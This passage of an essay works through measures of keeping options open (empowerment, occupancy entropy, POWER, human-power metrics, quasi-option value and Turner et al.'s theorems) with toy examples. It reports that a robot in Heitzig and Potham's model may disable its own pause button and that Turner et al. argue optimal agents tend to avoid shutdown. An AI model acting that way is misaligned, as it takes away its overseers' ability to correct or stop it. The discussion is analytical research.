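Here q is the observer's guess about the action, and the average is over the agent's actions and their outcomes. In an ordinary Bellman equation the reward doesn't depend on the policy, but here the best policy depends on q and the best q depends on the policy, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists. Leibfried and his co-authors prove that exactly one set of values satisfies the equation. They find it by alternately improving q for the current policy and the policy for the current q before each update of V. The error after i updates is at most γⁱ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible one-step payoff, so each further update multiplies the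 bound by γ.

In the hub, the next state always reveals the action, so q is 1 and the empowerment bonus equals an entropy bonus. With either bonus at a weight of 1, an agent that knows A is right earns about 0.55 less return. The two bonuses differ in the locked room with four dead buttons, where the next state reveals nothing about which button the agent pressed, so the empowerment bonus is zero.

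The paper also shows how empowerment can conflict with reaching a goal. In one grid world, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent has no further choices there and the values based on empowerment alone are low. In another, a 16 × 16 grid with the goal in the lower left, these values are highest in the open area at the upper right.

The larger tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which programs learn to control jointed bodies. Leibfried and his co-authors compared their two methods with three standard learning algorithms, DDPG, PPO and SAC, running each with ten random seeds. They weighted reward at 10 and empowerment at 0.1, after initial experiments on two of the tasks. Both methods learned faster at the start on three pendulum tasks. The joint method, which learns both objectives together, also helped early on with a four-legged body called Ant. It beat DDPG and PPO on every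 task except Hopper but was not consistently better than SAC. The other method, which adds separately computed empowerment to SAC, improved SAC on the Hopper and Humanoid tasks but did not help on every task. The researchers report these results as learning curves, without a table of scores. They suggest the results were mixed because a task may give high rewards in states with low empowerment.

These were early results, and later work has mostly treated empowerment as an aid to learning. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines it with an analysis of which states and actions influence reward, to make exploration more efficient. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recorded behaviour and uses it as a bonus in tasks such as moving a cube or navigating a maze. On five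 combinations of task and data, the bonus led to faster learning and better performance than the baseline algorithm alone.

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data* also compares ways of estimating empowerment. One older method gives its maximum value almost everywhere, another picks up only coarse trends, and a third is virtually unbounded. The third is a problem because the earlier limit on regret, βH/(1 − γ), requires a measure that never exceeds H. Even the exact value of empowerment can be infinite. Belikov gives the example of continuous actions whose effects an agent can observe with perfect precision, so that an action can carry any amount of information. A designer can add noise to keep the value finite, but H then depends on the amount of noise.

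### Entropy over future paths

An agent could also value a state for the variety of futures that begin there. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a *causal entropic force*, which *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes as a drive towards states with more future paths available, with every path counted as equally likely. From the hub there are 1 + 3n paths of n steps, because the agent can stay there throughout or enter one of three rooms at any step. Over five steps there are 16 paths, or 4 bits, compared with 0 bits from inside a room. The hub scores 4 bits instead of 2 because this measure treats entering A now and entering A a step later as different futures, even if nobody cares about the timing.

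Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that the proposal is incomplete. If random disturbances are the same in every state and time moves in discrete steps, the entropy of future trajectories is the same wherever the agent starts, so no force pushes it in any direction. The objection does not apply to the hub, because a locked door removes moves and so makes the entropy different on the other side. But whether the force exists at all depends on how the modeller describes the randomness.

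Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, remove external reward altogether. Under their *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent maximises

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [ w₁ H(a | s) + w₂ H(s′ | s, a) ],

where H(a | s) is the entropy of its choice of action at step t, H(s′ | s, a) is the entropy of what happens next, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. They prove that entropy is the only measure with three properties: rarer paths add more, the measure changes smoothly, and the contributions of successive parts of a path add up. Food has value for such an agent only because starving would put an end to its choices.

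The maximum occupancy principle was tested in a grid of four rooms, each with a food source, where agents lost one unit of energy per step. Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent stored enough energy to visit all four rooms. An agent that maximised food, with just enough random moves to survive as long, lingered at one source. An agent that moved at random soon died. When the occupancy agent's energy was low, it went for food with little or no variation, so its behaviour looked purposeful even though it had no goal. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that receive only noisy observations.

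In the hub, suppose each room allows only one action and w₁ = 1. No action has a random outcome, so w₂ makes no difference. The formula gives the hub a value of about 2.58, and the best policy stays with probability 0.77 at each step and takes each door with probability 0.076. If A is the right room, the agent's return is about 3.0, a regret of 7.0. This is more than an agent that never leaves the hub would get, but only because the agent sometimes enters A by chance.

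The principle works less well with dead buttons. If each room has four of them, the rooms offer as much action entropy as the hub, and the agent takes each of its four actions with equal probability. It no longer avoids being locked in, because a state counts as "death" only if it leaves the agent no choice of action, and actions that have no effect still count as a choice. Scoring actions by how far they depart from a default of choosing uniformly does not help either. Every state then has a value of 0 and, as Ramírez-Ruiz and his co-authors point out, the agent loses any preference for states with more actions. It has no reason to prefer the hub even if the rooms have no buttons.

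A positive weight w₂ adds the uncertainty that remains after an agent has acted, which empowerment subtracts. With the faulty doors and w₂ = 1, the agent's probability of leaving the hub at each step rises from 0.23 to 0.29, even though it can no longer choose a room. Ramírez-Ruiz and his co-authors made one of their four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it moved at random whatever it did. Agents with a positive w₂ either sought out the room or avoided it, depending on how much they valued later steps.

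### Averaging over goals

None of these measures includes what anybody might want. *POWER*, which Turner and his co-authors introduced in their work on optimal policies, is instead an average over possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the best return available from s for a given goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because no choice can affect it. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. Attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting side effects, also measures how well an agent could pursue other goals.

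The result depends on the distribution of goals. If every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the hub's POWER is 0.8, because an agent there can settle in the best of four states, and the largest of four such numbers averages 0.8. A room's POWER is 0.5. Now suppose the hub always gives 0.2 and exactly one of A, B and C, each equally likely, gives a reward of 1. The hub's POWER is then 1, because the agent can always move to the room with the full reward, and a room's is 1/3.

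| Measure | Ordinary hub | With 12 empty rooms | With faulty doors | Locked in A with four dead buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| One-step empowerment | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Highest action entropy in one step | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER, any state may be good | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| POWER, one of A, B and C is right | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

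Averaging over goals corrects for the faulty doors under either distribution, but it corrects for the empty rooms only if the distribution rules them out as goals. If rewards are arbitrary, any of the 12 empty rooms might be the best, so adding them raises the hub's POWER to 0.94 and lowers the bonus at which the agent stays from 2.67 to 1.81. If one of A, B and C is right, that bonus is 1.2 with or without the empty rooms. An agent that knows A is right still loses 8 if β is above 1.2.

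The paper from The Agency Challenge uses *Sokoban* to show why the distribution matters. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes but can't pull them, so a badly placed box may be stuck for good. A helper has five steps to push a box out of a place where a human can't reach it properly. If the helper pushes it up into a large room, the human can later move it to any of 8 spots. If it pushes the box into a corridor, there are only 2 or 3. A helper that counts options chooses the large room, but the targets are in the corridor, and the human can never get the box there afterwards. The moves in this demonstration were played by hand, not by a trained agent. In another setup, a small trained agent faced boxes whose colours appeared only after two steps, and it waited for the colour before pushing a box to a final position.

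One recommended measure is how well people could achieve each goal they might come to have, weighted by how likely that goal is. Suppose a helper can push a box into a room with 8 spots or a corridor with 3, and the human will want one particular spot. If all 11 spots are equally likely, pushing it into the room succeeds with probability 8/11 and into the corridor with 3/11, so the average favours the room, just as counting spots does. The helper chooses the corridor only if it thinks the human is more likely than not to want a spot there. Averaging corrects the count's mistake by using information about what people want, and a flat distribution contains none.

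This complicates the paper's recommendation to use a very diverse set of goals with a nearly uniform distribution. That choice protects against leaving out a goal that turns out to matter, but it moves the measure back towards counting. The paper also warns that a helper with influence over people's future goals could steer them towards ones that are easy to satisfy, and it suggests limiting how quickly the distribution may change.

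POWER also doesn't fully solve the problem of states that an agent can't aim at. It uses the best return that any policy could achieve, so a person who wants a particular configuration of the Rubik's cube gets full credit for it even without knowing how to produce it. The Sokoban paper's measure instead uses what people would achieve by trying. In the hub, an agent that knows it wants A but can't tell the doors apart succeeds one time in three. POWER is still 1, while a measure based on the agent's ability is 1/3. To calculate the ability-based measure, a designer needs a model of how the agent makes decisions as well as a distribution over goals.

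Using empowerment when the distribution is unknown has some theoretical support. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) considers an assistant helping a person who chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Under certain assumptions, and over a long enough horizon, maximising a form of empowerment guarantees a minimum for the square of the person's average reward. The average is over the rewards the person might have, so a particular person whose targets are all in the corridor may still do badly.

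### Commitments that give other people options

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, include human error in the measure from the start. They imagine a robot that doesn't know what people want and tries to increase their power to achieve whatever they may want. A person's power in state s is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over possible goals g, V(s, g) is the probability that the person achieves g by trying, and ζ is a number above 1 that makes reliable options count for more. A person who can achieve any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, so the hub again gives 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses with four different outcomes has 0.

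Because people make mistakes, extra options can reduce their power. Suppose a person is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to pick the action that serves their goal as any particular other action. With k actions, each serving a different goal, the person succeeds with probability 7.4/(7.4 + k − 1). At ζ = 2, the person's power is 1.02 bits with 4 actions, 1.09 with 6 and 0.80 with 16, so adding 12 rooms to the hub would make the person less powerful. Heitzig and Potham give the best number of actions as (eᵇ − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 6.4 here, where b = 2. But their formula gives every goal equal weight, so a robot that had to remove options would have no reason to remove an empty room before A, unless its designer had left empty rooms off the list of goals.

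Heitzig and Potham also show how one agent can increase another's options by reducing its own. Suppose a robot operates the doors to rooms A and B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and commits itself to opening A for one and B for the other, the person can reliably reach either room and has 1 bit of power. If the robot only plans to respond this way, the person in the model assumes that it will do the worst thing still open to it. Neither button then seems better, so the person presses one at random and succeeds half the time. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. The robot therefore adds 2 bits to the person's power by giving up its freedom to respond differently. Schelling's buyer, by contrast, commits himself in order to leave the seller less choice.

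Heitzig and Potham build this result into the model. To give the robot a reason to make commitments, they assume that people are this cautious, and they say the assumption isn't meant to be realistic. Someone who already trusted the robot and knew which button did what would gain nothing from the promise.

The same objective makes the robot hesitate over irreversible actions. A command may be a mistake, and if the robot carries out an irreversible one at once, the person can't change their mind. The robot therefore asks for confirmation, but it eventually obeys, because a person whose commands never take effect has no choice to preserve. In a minimal version of the model with a patient person who errs 10% of the time, the robot asks twice before obeying.

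Heitzig and Potham tested a learning version in a small grid world where a locked door separated a human from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know the human's goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The environment contained one robot and one human, so the test shows only that the objective can produce this behaviour in a simple case. Heitzig and Potham also analysed other situations and found that the robot may disable its own pause button if it judges that people would have much less power without its help. They call for independent attempts to find further faults in the approach.

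## When is an uncertain goal a reason to pay for options?

Not knowing the goal is a common reason for keeping options open, as it was for Heitzig and Potham's robot. But it doesn't by itself justify giving up reward, because it also matters whether the agent will know more by the time it has to commit.

Suppose nobody will ever tell the agent in the hub which of the three rooms is right. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, in which the weight d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. An agent that never learns its goal has to behave in the same way whatever the goal is, so these weights don't depend on the goal. If goal g has probability p(g) and gives rewards R_g, the policy's expected return is

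Σ_g p(g) Σ d(s, a) R_g(s, a) = Σ d(s, a) R̄(s, a),

where R̄ is the average of the possible rewards. The agent should therefore act exactly as if it were certain that its reward was R̄. In the hub, that means acting as if every room gave 1/3 per step, so it goes through a door at once for an average of 3.33.

An agent like this may still stay where it is. If only one of six rooms is the right one, going through a door is worth 1.67 on average, so the agent does better to stay in the hub, where it gets 2. It would stay even if all six doors were sealed, so it isn't staying to keep its options open, though it looks that way.

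Now suppose the agent learns which room is right just before it has to choose. It can then follow the best policy for each goal, so its expected return is the average of the returns from those policies, rather than the highest average a single policy could achieve. With only one door open, for example, it enters if that room is right and otherwise stays in the hub, for an expected return of 10/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 4.67.

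| Doors open | Return if nobody ever names the room | Return if somebody names it before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 7.33 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 10 |

An agent that expects the news should pay up to 2.67 for each door. One that doesn't should pay 1.33 for the first door and nothing for the others, although it is just as uncertain about the goal.

### What a taste for larger menus reveals

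Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, approached the problem from the other end. He asked what an observer can infer about somebody's uncertainty from the menus they choose. Besides ordinary consistency, he assumed two things about how the person ranks menus:

1. A menu is at least as good as any menu that contains only some of its items.
2. If adding certain items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that includes the first doesn't improve that one either.

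The second axiom rules out a person who sees no value in adding a corkscrew to a menu of bread, but does see value in adding one to a menu of bread and wine. That preference would make sense if the person could take both the wine and the corkscrew, but here they can take only one item.

Kreps proved that anybody who satisfies both axioms, choosing among a finite number of items, ranks menus as if by the formula

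V(M) = Σ_s max over b in M of U(b, s),

where each s is a taste the person might have later and U(b, s) is how much they would then like item b. In other words, they act as if they will find out their taste, take the best item for it, and add up the results over all the tastes they might have. It is easy to see why this satisfies the second axiom. If chicken isn't better than everything else on a menu under any taste, it can't be better than everything on a larger menu.

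A person who strictly prefers a menu of beef and chicken to either dish alone must be unsure which she will want, because an extra dish is worth nothing to someone who already knows. She must also expect to find out before she orders. If she had to order without knowing, she would value each menu by the dish she expects to enjoy most on average, and a menu of both would be worth no more than the better dish alone. Her preference is therefore evidence only of uncertainty that she expects to resolve before she orders.

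The observer can't tell from Kreps's formula which tastes she has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. With three dishes, two quite different sets of tastes fit this behaviour:

| Dish | Liking under tastes 1, 2 and 3 (first set) | Liking under tastes 1, 2 and 3 (second set) |
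|---|---|---|
| Beef | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Chicken | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Fish | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first set and 3, 5 and 6 under the second, so the ranking is the same. But in the first set the person always has one favourite and likes the other two equally, while in the second she never likes two dishes equally.

Dekel and his co-authors solve this problem by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers either beef or a coin toss between chicken and fish, and a coin toss between beef and chicken is then added. Under the first set of tastes, the menu's value stays at 5. Under the second, it rises from 4.5 to 5, because a person with taste 2 would choose the new coin toss. An observer can therefore tell the two sets of tastes apart by asking the person whether she wants the new coin toss on the menu.

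They show that the set of tastes is essentially unique if each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. Besides basic consistency, the main requirement is that the person doesn't care whether she may also pick at random among the items on a menu. They also show that a person who is more uncertain, in a sense they define, has a larger set of tastes. Unlike Kreps, they allow her to prefer a smaller menu, for example because she fears temptation. Some tastes can then count against a menu, and her choices reveal which ones.

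Her choices still don't reveal how likely she thinks each taste is. A taste with probability 1/2 and 1 at stake adds as much to the formula as one with probability 1/4 and 2 at stake. Someone who gives something up to keep an option may therefore think she will probably want it, or think that unlikely but care a great deal if she does. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, criticizes existing representations for the same reason, and tries to separate tastes from beliefs by letting the choice of menu depend on information the person receives.

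Dekel and colleagues were mainly interested in people who can't list everything that might happen. They show that such a person may still behave as if she had a complete list of the ways she might later rank her options, but they leave open whether she really foresees those possibilities. An agent with an uncertain goal can therefore have a sensible policy on options without describing every event that might change the goal, but it does need some view of how its choices might then turn out.

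### Quasi-option value

Menu theory describes someone who values options, but leaves out what she gives up while she keeps them open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) included that loss in a model of a government deciding whether to develop land. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with two periods. The government can develop the land in either period but can't undo the development, and it learns the later benefits at the start of the second period.

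Suppose a government can build a dam in a valley. If it builds now, the dam brings in 10 during the first period. In the second period, the dam will be worth either 40 or −30, with equal probability, depending on how much people turn out to value the valley it floods. Without a dam, the valley is worth 0, and later payoffs count as much as present ones.

Building now is worth 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 30 = 15. If the government waits but learns nothing, it builds in the second period, because the average payoff is still positive, and gets 5. If it waits and does learn, it builds only after good news, which is worth ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20. *Quasi-option value* is the gain from using the news, given that the government has waited:

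E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]} = 20 − 5 = 15.

Here B(1) and B(0) are the second-period payoffs with and without the dam, and E is the average over what the government might learn. The result is never negative, because choosing the best action for each outcome can't do worse on average than choosing one action for all of them. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have nonetheless replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages.

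Waiting is worth 20 and building now is worth 15, so waiting is better even though the dam looks profitable today. If the immediate gain were larger, the government would lose more by waiting, and at an immediate gain of 15 the two choices would be equal.

| Policy | Payoff if the news is good | Payoff if the news is bad | Average payoff | Average informed regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 50 | −20 | 15 | 10 |
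| Wait, then decide without news | 40 | −30 | 5 | 20 |
| Wait, then decide with news | 40 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

If the news is good, the government that waited gets 40 when it could have had 50, so its informed regret is 10. This happens half the time, but waiting was still the best choice given what the government knew, so its ordinary regret is zero. Critics who look only at successful projects will always find that the delay lost money, because waiting helps only when bad news leads the government not to build the dam.

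The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for quasi-option value. Irreversibility can be a matter of degree. If the government could demolish the dam for k at the start of the second period, building now would be worth 30 − k/2 for any k up to 30. Waiting is worth 20, so building now is better whenever demolition costs less than 20. A government that can reverse a commitment at moderate cost should therefore often commit immediately and reverse course if the news is bad.

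The model applies whatever makes the later payoff uncertain. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives option values from uncertainty about future preferences and finds that, under certain conditions, they have the same effect as a lower discount rate on future benefits. Quasi-option value also does not depend on risk aversion. Fisher contrasts it with an older "option value" in environmental economics, which comes from risk aversion and can be positive or negative.

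### Two option values that differ

Economists who study business investment define option value differently. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare a firm that can wait and learn before deciding whether to invest with one that must invest now or never. In the dam example, being able to wait is worth 20 and having to decide now is worth 15, so option value by their definition is 5, while quasi-option value is 15.

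Fisher argued that the Dixit–Pindyck option value and quasi-option value were equal. His derivation cancels the first-period terms, which is valid only if waiting is best whether or not the government expects news. Here they don't cancel, because the government would wait if it expected news and build at once if it didn't. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that the two values differ, and works out how to use each. The Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much better off the government is because it can wait for news. Quasi-option value measures the benefit of news to a government that has already decided to wait.

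A government can therefore go wrong by comparing the profit from building now with quasi-option value alone. Traeger's rule is to build now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

Net present value is the gain from building now instead of never, which is 15. *Simple option value* is the gain from being able to build later instead of never, without any news, which is 5. The government should wait because the net present value of 15 is less than the quasi-option value of 15 plus the simple option value of 5. Comparing net present value with quasi-option value alone can give the wrong answer. If the immediate gain were 12 instead of 10, net present value would be 17, which is more than the quasi-option value of 15, but waiting would still be better because it is worth 20. It is also a mistake to add quasi-option value to the 20 from waiting with news, which already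 includes it.

Investing now can be better than waiting even when the quasi-option value is positive. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays 4 or 0 with equal chances, so investing now is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits learns the payoff and invests only if it is 4, which is worth ½ × 3β on average, where β is the second-period discount factor. Waiting is better only if β is above 2/3. If β is lower, learning the payoff first still has value, but not enough to make up for the delay.

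The choice also needn't be all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible. Suppose that the government can build any share x of the dam now, for an immediate gain of 10(2x − x²), and that the later payoff is proportional to the share built. The first parts of the dam then bring in most of the immediate gain. Without news, the government should build the whole dam at once. With news on the way, it should irreversibly commit to a quarter now and decide about the rest later, which is worth 20.6 on average, compared with 20 for building nothing until the news arrives.

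### How much the agent expects to learn

So far the government has learned either everything or nothing. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984), Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy studied the cases in between. They call one starting position more flexible than another if, roughly, it gives the agent at least as wide a choice of later positions for any given cost of moving. They measure the information to come by how much it is likely to change the agent's beliefs. An agent that expects a reliable report knows that its probabilities will change a lot, but not in which direction. Jones and Ostroy show that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects its beliefs to change more should choose a more flexible position.

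We can see why by making the news about the dam unreliable. Suppose a survey correctly predicts the later payoff with probability a, whichever payoff it is. After a good survey, the dam's expected later payoff is 70a − 30, and after a bad one it is 40 − 70a. If a is above 4/7, the government builds only after a good survey, and waiting is worth

½(70a − 30) = 35a − 15.

This is 9.5 if the survey is right 70% of the time, 16.5 if it is right 90% of the time, and 20 if it is always right. Waiting beats building now only if the survey is right more than 6/7 (about 86%) of the time.

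A survey that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing. It would change the government's beliefs, but the government would build the dam even after an unfavorable result, because the expected later payoff would be 1.5. Information is a reason to wait only if it could change what the agent does.

Greater uncertainty about the later payoff makes flexibility more valuable only if the government will learn the answer. If the later payoff were 400 or −390 instead of 40 or −30, its average would still be 5, so building now would still be worth 15 and waiting without news would still be worth 5. With reliable news, however, waiting would be worth 200.

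### Waiting until a project is worth twice its cost

In the dam example, all the news comes at once, on a known date. Investors more often learn a little at a time, and may never know everything. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, study a firm or government that can pay a fixed cost F at any time for a project currently worth V. Their opening example is a canal through the Everglades, which a government can postpone building but can't undo once it is built. V changes at random, growing at an average rate α with variance σ² per year, and the investor discounts future payoffs at a rate ρ.

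Since V can rise or fall by any amount, the investor needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Suppose they invest the first time V reaches some level C. The profit is then C − F, but they have to discount it because it may take a long time to arrive. McDonald and Siegel show that this rule is worth

(C − F)(V/C)^ε,

where ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ. A higher C gives a larger profit but a longer wait. The best choice is

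C = F × ε/(ε − 1).

For example, if the average growth rate is 0 and the variance and interest rate are both 0.02, the equation becomes ε(ε − 1) = 2, so ε = 2 and the investor should wait until V is twice F. If V and F are both 1 today, investing now gives no profit. Waiting until V reaches 1.5 is worth 0.5/1.5² = 0.22, waiting for 2 is worth 1/2² = 0.25, and waiting for 3 is worth 2/3² = 0.22. According to the abstract of the version published in 1986, it is also best for reasonable parameter values to wait until benefits are twice the cost.

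Waiting matters less than the threshold suggests. An investor who invests when V is 1.5 gets 0.5, while the right to invest at the best time is worth (1.5/2)² = 0.5625. The regret is about 0.06, or 11% of that value. At V = 1.9, the regret is only 0.0025. An investor who invests as soon as V reaches F loses the full 0.25, but one who waits for a fair margin above F loses little by investing before the threshold.

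The threshold also depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising the variance to 0.04 increases it from 2 to 2.62 times the cost, because the investor can profit from a large rise in V and doesn't have to invest after a large fall. Raising the interest rate to 0.05 reduces it to 1.56, because delay then loses more. If the project loses 5% of its value in an average year, the threshold is about 1.2. McDonald and Siegel derive these effects for investors who don't mind risk, and warn that risk aversion can reverse some of them. If the investor could always recover the full cost, they would have no reason to wait.

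### How people overstate option value

An advocate of delay needs to show that the agent will learn enough, in time, and will still be able and willing to act on it. Pointing to something uncertain is not enough, because that is almost always possible. The dam example assumes that all these conditions hold, and even then waiting is better by only 5.

The news the government is waiting for may not come. If it arrives with probability r, and the government builds if it doesn't arrive, waiting is worth 5 + 15r, which is more than building now is worth only if r is above 2/3. The risk that no news comes is a particular problem when the uncertainty is about goals. A survey can show how many people visit a valley, but someone who is unsure whether wilderness matters for its own sake may be just as unsure in 30 years. That person should act on the average of the views they find plausible, as the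 agent in the hub does when nobody will name the room.

Sometimes the agent learns only by acting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anybody developed the land. Suppose instead that the government learns how people value the valley only by building a quarter of the dam, and that every payoff is proportional to the share built. Building that quarter now is worth 3.75, and deciding about the rest after learning this is worth 15, for a total of 18.75. Building everything now is worth 15, and waiting is worth only 5 because the government learns nothing. Building a quarter is therefore the best choice even though it is irreversible, because it lets the government make a better-informed decision about the rest.

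Waiting can also close options. A rival may launch the product first, or an endangered species may die out while officials study it. If the chance to build the dam survives with probability p, waiting is worth 20p, so waiting is better only if p is above 3/4. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a constant risk that the project becomes worthless has the same effect on the threshold as an equal increase in the interest rate. With a risk of 10% per year, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 2 to 1.33 times the cost.

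Acting and waiting may both cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of investment that owners can't easily convert to other uses. A government that is unsure how fast a fish stock is declining could delay a ban and risk losing the stock, or ban fishing now and leave people with boats they can't use. Either choice gives up something that later information might show to be valuable, so the government can't keep every option open and has to decide which to keep.

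Finally, the agent might never use the option. The value of 20 for waiting assumes that the government builds the dam whenever the news is good. If the government reconsiders the dam with probability q, and otherwise leaves the valley empty, waiting is worth 20q and is the better choice only if q is above 3/4.

These risks add up quickly. Suppose the chance to build survives with probability 0.9, the government returns to the question with probability 0.9, and news has arrived by then with probability 0.9, all independently. Waiting is then worth

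0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5) = 14.985,

which is slightly less than the 15 from building now.

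## Do most goals favour keeping options open?

In the examples so far, an agent that already knew its goal had no reason to give up reward for options. A theorem about Markov decision processes seems to contradict this. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, moving towards states with more options is optimal for most goals, even if the agent knows its goal exactly. They wanted to clarify a dispute about whether highly intelligent AI agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, but the theorem applies to optimal policies in general.

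### A building with five places

Suppose the agent starts in an entrance hall, which it has to leave at the first step and can't return to. It can go to the hub or into another locked room, X. From the hub it can stay or enter A, B or C, as before. This time we draw a reward per step for each of the five places (X, the hub, A, B and C) independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent knows all five rewards before it moves.

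A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it heads for the best of the five places. X is the best in one case out of five, so the agent goes to the hub in the other four. In one of those four, the hub is the best and the agent stays there. In the other three, it leaves for a room at the next step.

Under most goals, the agent therefore goes to the hub, but most agents that go there leave immediately. No more agents end up at the hub than at X.

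### Counting goals by swapping rewards

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any five different numbers can be assigned to the five places in 120 ways, and each assignment is a possible goal. We can leave out the entrance hall because its reward doesn't affect either choice. When Turner and colleagues claim that "most" goals favour one action over another, they mean that in every such set of rearrangements, at least as many goals favour the first action as favour the second. For a very patient agent, 96 of the 120 goals favour the hub and 24 favour X.

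The proof works by swapping rewards. Let x, h, a, b and c be the rewards in X, the hub, A, B and C. The agent prefers X if

x > (1 − γ)h + γ max(h, a, b, c).

The right-hand side is the discounted average reward per step from going to the hub and then to the best place available from there. It can't be less than h, so the agent prefers X only if x is greater than h. If we swap the rewards of X and the hub, the agent prefers the hub, because it could get x per step by staying there, while X gives only h. Every goal that favours X therefore has a partner that favours the hub, and no two goals share a partner, so at least as many goals favour the hub as favour X.

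Turner and colleagues generalise this argument in their Proposition 6.9. If the patterns of state visits available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, and the agent can't reach the same states in some other way, then most goals favour the first action at least as much as the second. In this example, staying in the hub forever is a relabelled copy of staying in X forever. Turner and colleagues also apply the proposition to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

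### What patience changes

Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate, but the size of the majority depends on how patient the agent is. In this building, if the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent goes to the hub with probability 0.5 + 0.3γ. This is almost 0.8 for a very patient agent, 0.77 at γ = 0.9 and one half for a myopic agent, so impatience weakens the tendency but can't reverse it.

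Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this proposition's symmetry requirement is hard to satisfy. Their Theorem 6.13 applies to more environments, since it compares only the states or cycles in which an agent can end up. But it covers only γ = 1, where the agent maximises its long-run average reward and ignores any reward it collects on the way.

When only this weaker symmetry holds, impatience can reverse the result. Suppose an entrance hall has doors to two locked rooms, X and Y, and to a corridor that leads to A, B and C. The agent can't stay in the corridor, and all six places have independent, uniformly distributed rewards. A very patient agent takes the corridor in three cases out of five. A myopic agent takes it only if the corridor's own reward is higher than those of both X and Y, which happens in one case out of three. When γ is about 0.75, the agent is equally likely to take the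 corridor or enter one of the locked rooms. Less patient agents usually enter X or Y, even though the corridor leads to more places.

A corollary of Theorem 6.13 applies to very patient agents that could remain forever in any one of two or more states. For each of these states, most goals make it at least as good to end up somewhere else. Turner and colleagues use this to argue that such agents tend to avoid being shut down, which they model as a state with no exit. In *Pac-Man*, for example, most possible rewards favour not being killed by a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

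The same corollary applies to the hub, and for four goals out of five it is better to end up somewhere else. But unlike a state with no exit, the hub is somewhere an agent can pass through on its way to a better place.

### When more options are a detour

A state's POWER is the average return an optimal agent could get from it across many goals. Moving to the state with more POWER is not always optimal for most goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of goals.

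We get the same numbers from a landing that has doors to two rooms and is next to a lounge. The agent can go straight to the landing, where it has to choose a room, or to the lounge, where it can stay or continue to the landing. The lounge gives it three possible final places and the landing gives it two. With uniform rewards, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3. But a very patient agent goes to the lounge only if the lounge is the best of the three places, because otherwise going there first wastes a step.

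Gaining options may also mean giving up something else. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

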